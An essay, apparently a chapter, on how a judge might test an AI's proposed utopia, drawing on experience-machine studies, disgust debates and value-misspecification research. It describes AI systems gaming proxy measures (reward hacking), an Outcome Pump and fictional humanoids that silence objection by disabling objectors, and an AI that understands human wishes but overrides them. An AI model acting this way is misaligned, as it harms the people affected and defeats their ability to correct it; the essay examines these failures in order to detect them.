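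Suppose the whispering devices spread by accident, and we lock some textbooks away so that people still have something to discover. If the devices then broke down, we would certainly unlock the medical textbooks, but a judge might be happy to leave the solutions to famous mathematical puzzles locked away. Considering each kind of textbook separately is more informative than a verdict on the whole world, because it distinguishes the part of the judge's objection that holds up from the part that may have been habit.

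Both tests deal only with consequences, and Bostrom and Ord say that the tests can't fully address moral constraints on what we may do to people. Such a constraint is at issue when the humanoids operate on Sledge's brain because he tries to stop them. A judge who condemns the operation as a violation would welcome less forced brain surgery than there is now, so they aren't claiming that the present amount is optimal.

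### What happened when philosophers reversed the experience machine

The best evidence of how far a reversal can change people's verdicts comes from a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined an *experience machine* that could give a person any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. Many philosophers took this refusal as a refutation of hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

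In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told undergraduates that their whole life so far had been a program in such a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also points to risk aversion as a possible influence.

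Each version went to only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. The reversal also makes status quo bias favor the machine rather than removing the bias.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to find a neutral position. He gave Nozick's own scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Other students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. A narrow majority thought the machine was the better choice for him.

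In *There's No Place Like Home*, a talk on the experiments, Weijers (2019) attributes only about 12 percentage points of this change to neutralizing status quo bias, with about 12 more from choosing for a stranger and about 16 from removing other distractions. One distraction is that people don't accept the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a third of the students who chose reality in Nozick's version had disregarded some part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. A judge who recoils from a future because they don't believe it will work as described is making a factual prediction, which they should check against the evidence.

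Boris also expects far more pleasure in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online which one Boris should choose. Of these, 73 said reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study is badly flawed because nobody could answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, so the missing option probably didn't create the majority. Still, a forced choice can't show how strongly people prefer reality, and they may give it up for enough pleasure.

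| Experiment | The choice | People | Share favoring reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger used to both; machine more pleasant | 77 | 45.5% |
| Rowland | A stranger used to both; equally pleasant | 81 | 90% |

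A Last Judge can imagine a stranger who has spent alternate years in the present and in the proposed future, and ask which would be better for that person from now on. In the case of the hidden textbooks, the answer probably depends on whether the stranger has a sick child. In the case of the humanoids, it may depend on how much pain the stranger is in, since someone who could never lift a hammer loses little by living without one. The judge has to imagine different strangers to notice this, because a judge who always imagines someone like themselves will bring their own habits back into the judgment.

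### Trying the reaction on the past

A judge can also test their reaction by stating it as a general rule, such as "refuse any society whose marriages disgust me", and imagining that people in the past had applied that rule to changes that have since happened. They then ask whether we would regret the result.

Yudkowsky uses his example of Americans in 1800 to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. A Last Judge of 1800 who gave the past that veto and shared the abolitionists' aversion to interracial marriage would have rejected the America of 2000, and the end of slavery with it. The aversion was still widespread in 1958, when the polling company Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people and 4% approved. Approval was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans. It first reached a majority in 1997 and was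 94% in 2021. A Last Judge chosen at random from the Americans of 1958 would almost certainly have counted these marriages against a future that contained them.

Yudkowsky also wonders which of our ordinary practices will look like crimes to our descendants. His candidates include sending children to school, keeping chimpanzees in cages, and not knowing the basic laws of physics. The last raises a problem for the world with hidden textbooks that he invented a few years later, because people there may know only very basic science.

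The problem with the back-test is how we choose the cases. Suppose that 100 proposed changes horrified people at the time, and that the horror was right about 80 of them. People blocked those 80, and hardly anyone now remembers them. The other 20 went ahead, and we are glad of them. If we look only at changes that we now accept, we leave out every case in which the horror was right, so it seems to have been wrong 20 times out of 20. Over all the proposals, it was wrong 20 times out of 100.

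People who were horrified by compulsory sterilization were right, and we can see this because the United States carried it out. Reformers in the early 20th century promoted it as scientific progress, the Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 by eight votes to one, and the states sterilized more than 60,000 people. Many Catholics had opposed it all along. A fair test of horror against past cases would include ones like this as well as proposals that were never carried out. Nobody has a complete list of those proposals, so a person judging a future can't calculate a trustworthy error rate for horror in general.

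They can still use history to sharpen a particular objection. The principle "Never make people safe against their will" would have ruled out seat-belt laws, which many drivers resented and most now accept. "Never operate on people to stop them objecting" holds up much better, because it would have ruled out the lobotomies that doctors performed on difficult patients, and few of us regret giving those up. The back-test therefore weakens a general complaint about the humanoids' protectiveness but not the complaint about Sledge's operation.

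The objection to the hidden textbooks can also rest on a broad rule or a narrower one. A rule against keeping any scientific knowledge secret would have forbidden governments to conceal the design of nuclear weapons, but most people think governments should conceal it. A rule against keeping medical knowledge from sick people would have condemned the doctors who once routinely hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and hardly anyone wants that practice back. The judge should be careful when narrowing a rule, because anyone can fit a rule to a handful of known cases. The narrower rule deserves more trust if it also gives the right answer on cases the judge didn't have in mind when framing it.

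### Asking where the reaction comes from

A reaction may also lose its authority because of its source. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they were given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has any justification for it, since the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. The judge therefore has to ask whether they would feel the same horror even if the future contained nothing bad.

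In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), an essay against human cloning, Leon Kass says that people should be slow to dismiss their horror. He grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he believes that in the most important cases repugnance expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can adequately justify the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, and he thinks that failing to do so gives us no reason to distrust the horror. On this view, a Last Judge could refuse a future without being able to explain why.

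Martha Nussbaum replies in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is about contamination, and that people have repeatedly directed it at groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She prefers to rely on anger, because an angry person thinks that somebody has done harm, and others can check whether that is true. Daniel Kelly argues in *Yuck!* (2011) that disgust evolved to protect us from poisons and parasites. It produces many false alarms because eating a parasite is worse than wasting a harmless meal. Human groups later used this oversensitive response to enforce their norms and mark their boundaries. Kelly concludes that disgust should carry no weight in moral justification.

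An American who opposed interracial marriage in 1958 could have made Kass's appeal to wisdom beyond words. Kass needs a way to tell wise repugnance from foolish repugnance, and his examples don't supply one. Kelly's conclusion goes too far in the other direction. A response that raises many false alarms can still be evidence, as a smoke detector's alarm is. Nussbaum's advice is the most useful to a judge, who can try to restate disgust as a complaint about who suffers what. This is easy with the complaint about Sledge, but may be harder for a judge who finds the initiation rituals of the hidden-textbook world creepy.

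Psychologists have also tested whether disgust from an irrelevant source, such as a foul smell or a dirty desk, can make people's moral judgments harsher. Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that it can. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 such studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which is small. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to −0.01. In 2020, Ghelfi and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment with a bitter drink in 11 studies with over a thousand participants and found no effect on moral judgment.

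People judging a future therefore needn't worry much that unrelated disgust, such as at a bad smell in the room, has turned them against it. But these experiments don't settle the dispute between Kass and his critics, which is about disgust at the thing being judged. Someone disgusted by a marriage is reacting to the marriage itself, and their disgust may be a result of their opinion rather than its cause.

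### Arguments that debunk too much

The test of origin can be taken too far. Evolution shaped our values to some extent, and it favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Dale and Saad describe *evolutionary debunking arguments*, arguments that natural selection therefore wasn't tracking moral truth and that the values it shaped are unjustified. Local versions apply only to particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the favoring of one's own species, while global versions apply to all of morality. The conclusion of the most ambitious version they consider is that human values are deeply, universally and irreparably mistaken.

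A judge who accepted the ambitious version of the argument would have no basis for judging the future. They would have to disregard their horror at it, their approval of it, and the AI's reasons for proposing it if those came from human values. Asking for whatever the true moral theory recommends wouldn't help. As Dale and Saad point out, choosing that standard is itself a moral judgment, so the argument debunks it too.

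Dale and Saad say global arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, because when an argument attacks large parts of what we believe, we may have more reason to reject it than to give up the beliefs. They also distinguish arguments that leave room to correct a value from those that don't. Another response is to hold, as the philosopher Sharon Street does, that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On this view, evolution helped determine what is right for us, much as a society's customs determine its etiquette, and there is no independent moral truth that our evolved values could fail to match.

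A fair judge applies a debunking argument to both sides. Suppose someone argues that humans resent control only because their ancestors did better when nobody dominated them, so the humanoids' restrictions are nothing to worry about. Even if the history is right, evolution also gave us our fear of pain and death, and the humanoids' whole case depends on those fears. Anyone who uses the argument to dismiss the value of liberty but not the value of safety needs a reason to treat them differently. Similarly, the judge's love of open science may come from their schooling, but the delight in discovery that hiding the textbooks protects also has a causal history.

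Dale and Saad warn that an AI might change its own values in response to a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is sound. An AI that had done so could have an answer ready for every objection, and a judge should be suspicious of an answer that would work equally well against any objection.

Yudkowsky gives another reason to keep some trust in revulsion. People who fear what humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce tend to imagine something awful and say "Yuck". He replies that their ability to say this is also part of them, and that his proposal is meant to draw on that part. Nobody can correct human values without relying on some human reaction, so even a decision to overrule disgust has to rest on something else people care about.

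### Losses that are real

Some discomfort comes from losing valuable things that already exist, and it is neither prejudice nor a sign that the AI has made a mistake. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep such things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and also because of our own relation to it. He didn't think this was a reason to preserve injustice, and he accepted that large enough gains can outweigh the loss.

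Put in numbers, Cohen's view is that we should replace a thing of value *v* with one of value *w* only if *w* > *v* + *k*, where *k* is a premium for what already exists. Suppose an old library is worth 10, a network of secret guilds is worth 11, and *k* is 2. People who have the library should keep it. People who grew up with the guilds should keep those, even if the library were worth 12. Bostrom and Ord would suspect both groups of bias and ask why each prefers what it already has. If Cohen is right, each group can justifiably answer that what already exists deserves a premium. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued along these lines in 2015 that status quo bias can be rational.

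The results of the experience-machine studies fit this reading about as well as they fit a bias. De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by unplugging, and the philosopher Basil Smith objected that it is rational to hold on to people and places one values. Weijers later asked 140 Americans whether entering a machine permanently would be best for them, and 42% thought it would. He told 101 others that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group thought it would be best, although they would meet only simulated versions of those people. Much of the attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to the people in it. The 26-point difference may exaggerate this, because the second group could also have taken their friends' decisions as a recommendation.

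Transition costs can count against a change even if nobody is attached to what it replaces. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system, which is clearly better but may not be worth the trouble of switching. They add that people easily overstate such costs, since a society bears them once and keeps the benefits permanently. With a one-off cost *C* and a yearly gain *g*, the total gain equals the cost after *C*/*g* years.

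That sum can hide who loses. Suppose the hidden-textbook world arrives next year and is a fine place to grow up in. A sixty-year-old chemist has spent her career writing textbooks that are now locked in a vault, and she may not discuss them in public. Children will enjoy rediscovering chemistry, but she loses her life's work and won't live the *C*/*g* years. Her grief doesn't show that the new world is bad, or that she is prejudiced against it. An AI that understood her would count the loss and might wait until she had retired, or leave her a library. If the plan closes every library overnight for a slightly higher score, the judge has found something the AI may have failed to value.

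## Testing whether the AI has made a mistake about values

If an AI would close every library for a slightly higher score, the judge has reason to question both the AI's values and their own attachment to libraries. A well-meaning AI can produce a misjudged utopia in at least four ways, and the judge can look for signs of each in the plan. The judge may question the AI at length before giving a final answer of yes or no.

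| Error | Trace in the planned world | What to ask | What counts against the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief about facts | The promised benefit doesn't arrive | What does the plan predict, and would the AI drop it if the prediction failed? | The prediction is false, or the AI would go ahead anyway |
| A value left out | Something people care about has sunk to its minimum | What would it cost to restore a little of it? | It would cost almost nothing, but the AI has restored none |
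| A measurable stand-in for a value | The score has risen without the value rising | How exactly did the score go up? | It went up by a route nobody would want |
| People or beings not counted | Someone bears a cost that appears in no total | Whose lives did the AI include? | Someone who can be harmed is missing |

### False beliefs about the facts

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asked for the wrong box because he was mistaken about where the diamond was. An AI that wants what people want can make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale if it is wrong about how to get it. This error is the easiest to test for, because people who disagree about values can still agree on whether a prediction came true.

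The case for hiding the textbooks rests partly on a prediction that Yudkowsky explains in an earlier post, *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*. Social psychologists find that people value things more when they seem scarce, and try harder to get information they believe is secret. Anyone may study science today, but few do. If scientists locked their books in vaults and made applicants walk over hot coals to read them, he suggests, people would be desperate to get in. He wasn't seriously proposing this, at least not yet, because efficiency matters in fields such as medical research.

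Some of his readers doubted the prediction. One pointed out that British teenagers were giving up science for subjects such as media studies, which are just as open, so openness can't explain why science was losing students. Another observed that anyone can get a Bible free and people still value what it teaches. A practicing scientist objected that researchers rely on public criticism to find their mistakes. If so, people in the hidden-textbook world would believe more falsehoods about nature and have fewer ways to find out.

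A judge could ask the AI how many people would understand natural selection after fifty years of secrecy, compared with fifty years of open textbooks. If fewer would under secrecy, the AI can't defend secrecy as a way to help people understand. The judge should then ask whether the AI would unlock the textbooks. If it wouldn't, it was relying on another argument, probably that discovering something is better than being told it. The judge can't test that claim with a forecast and has to assess it as a value.

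The humanoids do fairly well on this test. Hammers do injure people, and people would have fewer accidents if nobody used them. Their claim to have eliminated unhappiness is weaker, since Underhill ends the story silently miserable in their care.

### A value left out

The humanoids' main error is to leave liberty out. Any short list of principles has this problem if, as Yudkowsky suggests, what people care about is a sum of hundreds of components. With 245 of them, a number he uses only for illustration, an AI that receives rough copies V₁ to V₁₀ of the first ten maximizes

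V₁(x) + V₂(x) + … + V₁₀(x)

when people care about

U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x).

The copying errors do some damage, but the larger problem is that the AI gives U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ no weight. Yudkowsky thinks real proposals would do even worse, because their designers usually want to give the AI ten moral statements rather than the ten emotions behind them. Because humans share the speaker's other drives, they understand that "protect people from harm" doesn't mean confiscating hammers. An AI without those drives would have to interpret the statement from its wording alone.

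Leaving something out isn't always disastrous. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen but mentions only the attic and the bedroom. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen or to make it dirtier. The omission becomes dangerous when the robot can get more of what the owner mentioned by using up something the owner left out.

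*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI in that position. In the model, people value many attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the AI's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the AI's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an included attribute, and get a higher score, so it would not have stopped there.

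Suppose a society divides 100 units of resources equally between safety and liberty. Both have diminishing returns, with *s* units of safety worth √*s* and *l* units of liberty worth √*l*. An AI that optimizes safety alone moves all 100 units to safety. If total value is the sum of the two square roots, it falls from 14.1 to 10. If it is their product, it falls from 50 to zero.

| Safety | Liberty | Sum of the square roots | Product of the square roots |
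|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 | 43.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The AI's decision to take the last unit of liberty reveals its mistake. Taking that unit raises the worth of safety by only 0.05, from 9.95 to 10, but lowers the worth of liberty from 1 to 0. An AI that gave liberty even a tenth of its proper weight would have left it alone. A judge should therefore look for things people care about that have fallen to zero, and ask how much would be lost by restoring a little of them. If Underhill were allowed to mend his own screen door, he would occasionally bruise a thumb. The humanoids' refusal suggests that they give liberty no weight, since even a small weight would be enough reason to let him have his hammer.

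Such a plan can look excellent at first. If the society had started with 10 units of safety and 90 of liberty, the sum would have risen from 12.6 to 14.1 before it fell to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example about a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to optimize only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off, and ends up lower than it started. The same happens whichever two they choose. A judge should look at where the plan ends up, because the first few years may be a real improvement.

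How much people lose depends on how their values combine. The sum in the example can't fall below 10, because liberty can't go below zero and complete safety is still worth something. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the loss can grow without limit if the neglected attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for it.

### When one flaw ruins the rest

The product is closer to MacAskill's model of the future's value, which multiplies several factors. He and Fin Moorhouse wrote *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They suggest that a single flaw could destroy most of the value of an otherwise splendid future. For example, people might be happy and free but all clones of one another, or happy and very diverse but engineered to be drones.

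They give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, which sounds good, but the product is 0.021. Raising only the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the product 0.64, about thirty times as high. If values multiply like this, a judge who averages the scores will miss the problem, so it is better to start with the lowest score.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected product is only about 0.03, largely because the factors are assumed to be independent. If all five always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. An AI that understands why people want liberty probably also understands friendship better, so we should expect its scores to be somewhat correlated.

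A pure product also seems too harsh in extreme cases, because it gives a world without liberty no value, however healthy and affectionate its people are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a flawed future to the life of someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain. That life could be far better, but few of us would call it worthless. The comparison supports the idea that one flaw can do enormous damage, but it doesn't show that one flaw removes all of a future's value. For the humanoids' future, the right score may lie between the 10 and the zero in the table.

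### A stand-in for the value

An AI may also have the right value in mind but pursue something easier to measure. Suppose the cleaning robot counts clean rooms, while its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. If the robot can clean either the attic and the bedroom or only the kitchen, it chooses the first option, which is worth 2.5 instead of 3. If the owner valued the kitchen at 2, that choice would have been correct. A crude measure can therefore work well until the AI faces two options where the one that scores higher on the measure is worth less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defines a measure as "hackable" if such a pair exists. A judge can try to find such a pair and check which option the AI has chosen.

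A measure's past success is weak evidence that it will still work once the AI is much more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on how the code does in simulated tests. If the AI does nothing, the grid works as before. If it acts at random, it will probably cause a few hiccups at most, since even getting a code change accepted takes competence. Only a very capable AI could find an extreme strategy that gets a high score and ruins everything else.

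Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Ten principles of a hundred characters each, at eight bits per character, carry at most 8,000 bits. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A judge could ask what the AI would have proposed with less optimization. If that milder plan scores almost as well and keeps far more of what people care about, the extra optimization probably raised the score without making the outcome better.

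The proof doesn't obviously apply to an AI whose objective people can keep correcting. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can gain from an AI with an incomplete objective if they update the objective as circumstances change. So the judge should also ask whether anyone can still change the AI's objective after the plan begins.

Minimizing complaints is a particularly poor goal, because complaints also fall when people become unable to make them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until the outcome its user specified comes about. It has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it. In one future, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes them before they can press it. This future scores very high by the machine's measure because the button was never pressed.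 The humanoids' operation on Sledge has a similar effect, because it leaves him unable to object. A judge who learns that complaints have fallen should find out what happened to the people who used to complain.

In the hidden-textbook world, the suspicious measure is the number of breakthroughs. People there can't share their findings, so a thousand of them can each discover the same law, and an AI that counts breakthroughs will count a thousand, even though humanity knows no more than it did after the first. That may be fine if the AI values the experience of discovery, but not if it was using breakthroughs to measure scientific progress. The judge could ask how many things somebody knows now that nobody knew a century ago, and how many diseases doctors can cure.

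### People and beings who were not counted

The AI's totals may be accurate for everyone they include and still leave someone out. Hiding the textbooks might suit people who are good at science and have time for it. A judge should ask about everyone else, such as a slow learner who would have enjoyed reading about stars but will never work out why they shine. The humanoids take every human into account, but if they have feelings of their own, the judge should also ask what permanent service is like for them.

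Moorhouse and MacAskill think digital beings, minds that run on computers, may come to outnumber biological ones. Suppose people own these minds as they own software today. The minds might suffer, or they might be reasonably content but have much worse lives than they could have had. If switching one off kills it, enormous numbers could die. And it might be wrong to own someone even if they enjoy their work.

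The AI could also make the opposite mistake. If digital beings get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see that as losing almost everything worthwhile. So the judge can't assume that including more beings on equal terms is always safe.

An AI may leave out a kind of being because of a false belief about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future decision-makers may convince themselves that digital beings are mere tools because it is convenient to believe, and that biased AI advisers could encourage them. When the AI leaves a kind of being out, the judge should ask what evidence the AI has that they can't be harmed. A lack of complaints is not good evidence if the beings have no way to complain.

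### Mistakes that nobody feels

So far the judge has had some chance of finding a person who is worse off. There may be no such person in Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live at any one time, "all wonderfully happy" and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. The description also rules out most suffering among animals and digital beings.

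Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this world could still contain a moral catastrophe, by which they mean the loss of a large part of the value it could have had:

- There may be far too few people. On the *total view* in population ethics, every additional happy life makes the world better, so a society that stays small wastes almost all its potential.
- People may have built their lives around the wrong account of well-being, for instance by pursuing friendship and achievement when only conscious experience matters, or the reverse.
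- People may discount the future, and so accept a small benefit now at the cost of much larger losses later.

The inhabitants may not notice any of this, because nobody misses a person who never existed, and people might even alter their own preferences so that they are content with a mediocre world. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that for most of history people lived amid slavery and the subjugation of women, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims.

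A judge can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious option, because often no option is safe on every reasonable view. For example, the total view may favor a future with vast numbers of people whose well-being is modest. But on a *critical-level view*, a life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold, so the same population could make the world worse. A judge who rejects every future that might contain a hidden catastrophe will therefore end up rejecting every future.

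Moorhouse and MacAskill say that futures like common-sense utopia would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms", but they reserve the word "eutopia" for futures with at least 90% of the value of the best ones humanity could feasibly achieve. Common-sense utopia could be a eutopia in the ordinary sense and still fall far below that bar. About twenty billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to the resources a civilization uses well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what is possible. That fraction doesn't measure how good it would be to live there.

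For a Last Judge, it matters whether the hidden mistake has victims. If people own and delete minds that want to go on living, their world is seriously wrong, however happy its citizens are. If a world's only fault is that it could have been larger, many people would say nobody has grounds to complain. Total utilitarians would disagree, but even they would prefer a common-sense utopia to extinction.

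It also matters whether people can correct the mistake later. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* expects well-intentioned people in control of an advanced AI to work out these questions afterward, and doubts that we need the answers now. That is reassuring only if the plan lets them act on the answers. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision of the future today. A small and pleasant society may be a fine place to start if its inhabitants can change course, but otherwise its shortcomings are permanent.

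### An AI that understands the objection

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", an AI gets values wrong despite understanding them. Its programmer wished for people to be happy and added 107 precautions, including one against tampering with their minds. The AI makes everyone young and healthy. It has worked out that men and women can't make each other as happy as ideal partners created for them could, so it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates such a partner for each of them. A man named Stephen Grass wakes up without his wife and daughter. The AI expects people to be considerably happier within about a week.

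The AI's prediction may well be right, so the test for false beliefs reveals no clear fault. The test for omitted values is more useful here. The AI has broken up every marriage between a man and a woman, including the happy ones, though letting devoted couples stay together would have reduced happiness only slightly by its own measure. The judge should also consider the new partners. Stephen's new partner is a conscious person, five minutes old, whom the AI made for him even though he wants his wife back.

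The AI tells Stephen that it knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but that it was not programmed to care. If a judge asked whether it understood human values, it would truthfully say yes. It is more useful to ask whether anything it understands about people's wishes would change its plan. One precaution does make it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death, but by then it has already separated everyone, and its changes remain in place.

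Some readers thought this world was good enough, or even a great improvement on ours, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. These readers may have noticed the broken marriages and thought that youth and health made up for them. If so, they agree with him about what the AI has left out but disagree about how much it matters.

### Where the tests assume the answer

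The test for omitted values relies on the judge's own list of what people care about, and it can't show whether the things on that list deserve any weight. An American judge in 1958 might well have listed racial separation. Looking at a future of full integration, they would have found no separation, noticed that the AI could restore a little by segregating a few towns, and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. They would have been right that the AI gave segregation no weight, but wrong to call that a mistake, because segregation deserves none.

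The arithmetic also depends on assumptions about values. Liberty's fall to zero looks suspicious in the example because both safety and liberty have diminishing returns. Suppose somebody thinks a unit of safety is always worth two units of liberty, however much of each there is. Moving all 100 units to safety then raises the value from 150 to 200, and the humanoids have made no mistake. Most of us would find that view of liberty repellent, but that is a disagreement about values, and we can't settle it by inspecting the AI's calculations.

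Moral views also differ on who counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill list the catastrophes that different views see in the present world. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists see the loss of species and ecosystems, and many religious believers see people following the wrong faith. If they all asked whom or what the AI had left out of the same future, each group would find a different omission.

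Yudkowsky's hidden-textbook world might fail by his own earlier list. In 2004 he guessed that a nice place to live would have background rules, something like laws of nature, that people could learn in full in a reasonable time. In the hidden-textbook world nobody is allowed to publish the rules, so most people will never learn them all. A judge using the 2004 list would conclude that the AI had left out people's interest in understanding their world. Someone who loves discovery could reply that people understand a rule properly only if they have worked it out themselves.

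## What the inhabitants' approval proves

The judge could ask the inhabitants of the hidden-textbook world whether they miss open science. Suppose nearly all say they love things as they are. As with horror, what their approval proves depends on how much more likely it is in a good but alien future than in a misjudged utopia.

Suppose a judge starts with a 30% chance that the future is bad, and inhabitants approve of 95% of good futures. If they would approve of only 10% of bad ones, their approval lowers the chance of a bad future to 4%. If they would approve of 60% of bad ones, it lowers the chance only to 21%, and at 95% it changes nothing. Disapproval can be stronger evidence. In the 60% case, it raises the chance of a bad future from 30% to 77%. Before relying on the inhabitants' approval, the judge therefore needs to know how likely they would be to approve of a bad future.

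### The contented citizens of *Brave New World*

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a future that most readers find appalling and most of its citizens sincerely like. Hatcheries grow children in bottles and sort them into castes, from Alphas, who do intellectual work, to Epsilons, who do menial work. Nurses give low-caste infants electric shocks when they crawl toward books and flowers, so the children will dislike both for life. A recorded voice tells sleeping children how glad they are to belong to their own caste. Adults who still feel uneasy take a drug called soma.

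In *Brave New World*, the director of a hatchery explains that conditioning is meant to make people like the social destiny they can't escape. If the state had given an Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste, a different job, it would have conditioned him to love that one. His contentment shows that the conditioning worked, but it isn't evidence of whether his job is a good way to spend a life.

The citizens also have little to compare their lives with. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, keeps the Bible in a safe and bans Shakespeare. People who become too individual to fit in go to live on islands, so a poll in London would miss those most likely to object.

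The citizens' contentment shows that their world isn't secretly miserable. For a hedonist, pleasure that comes from conditioning counts as much as any other, so sincere happiness could settle most of the question. A judge who thinks people need more than pleasure has to ask whether the citizens would notice if those other things were missing.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

People can come to like a poor situation without anyone conditioning them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms by adjusting to the options they have. The fox adjusts without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less.

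Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning, and restoring the options can help tell them apart. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, his indifference was probably adaptation. If he still prefers figs after eating plenty of grapes, he has learned that preference from experience.

The economist Amartya Sen cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Anyone who relied on these answers would have thought the widows healthier. Sen concluded that people who have been deprived for a long time may stop complaining and adjust their desires to what seems possible.

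According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), Martha Nussbaum considers the fox's preference suspect because going without grapes is the worse option, whatever made him prefer it. This lets a judge question people's contentment without knowing how it arose, but the judge must have a list of what people need. Nussbaum's early lists included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. She later changed the entry to being able to use the senses, in whatever combination a person has. A judge using the early list would have wrongly dismissed a contented deaf person's testimony because of an error in the list.

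### When the outsider is wrong

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns that outsiders often mistake a bargain for a damaged preference. A woman may go along with a custom that she knows is harmful because if she refused, she would lose a marriage and with it her livelihood. She can judge her situation well, and would choose differently if she had a better option. Someone who hears her defend the custom should find out what she would lose by refusing before deciding that she has been brainwashed.

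Elizabeth Barnes makes a related objection about disability. She argues that when disabled people say their lives go well, we can't dismiss them, as many people do, by assuming they have simply adapted to bad luck. That assumes disability is bad for people, which is what we are trying to find out. We would need independent evidence that their testimony is unreliable.

Some testimony also includes facts that outsiders can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralyzed at 42 and needed an assistant to reposition her every twenty minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, made art with her mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so she could eat lobster with friends. Even someone who distrusts reports of happiness can see work, friendship and achievement in that description.

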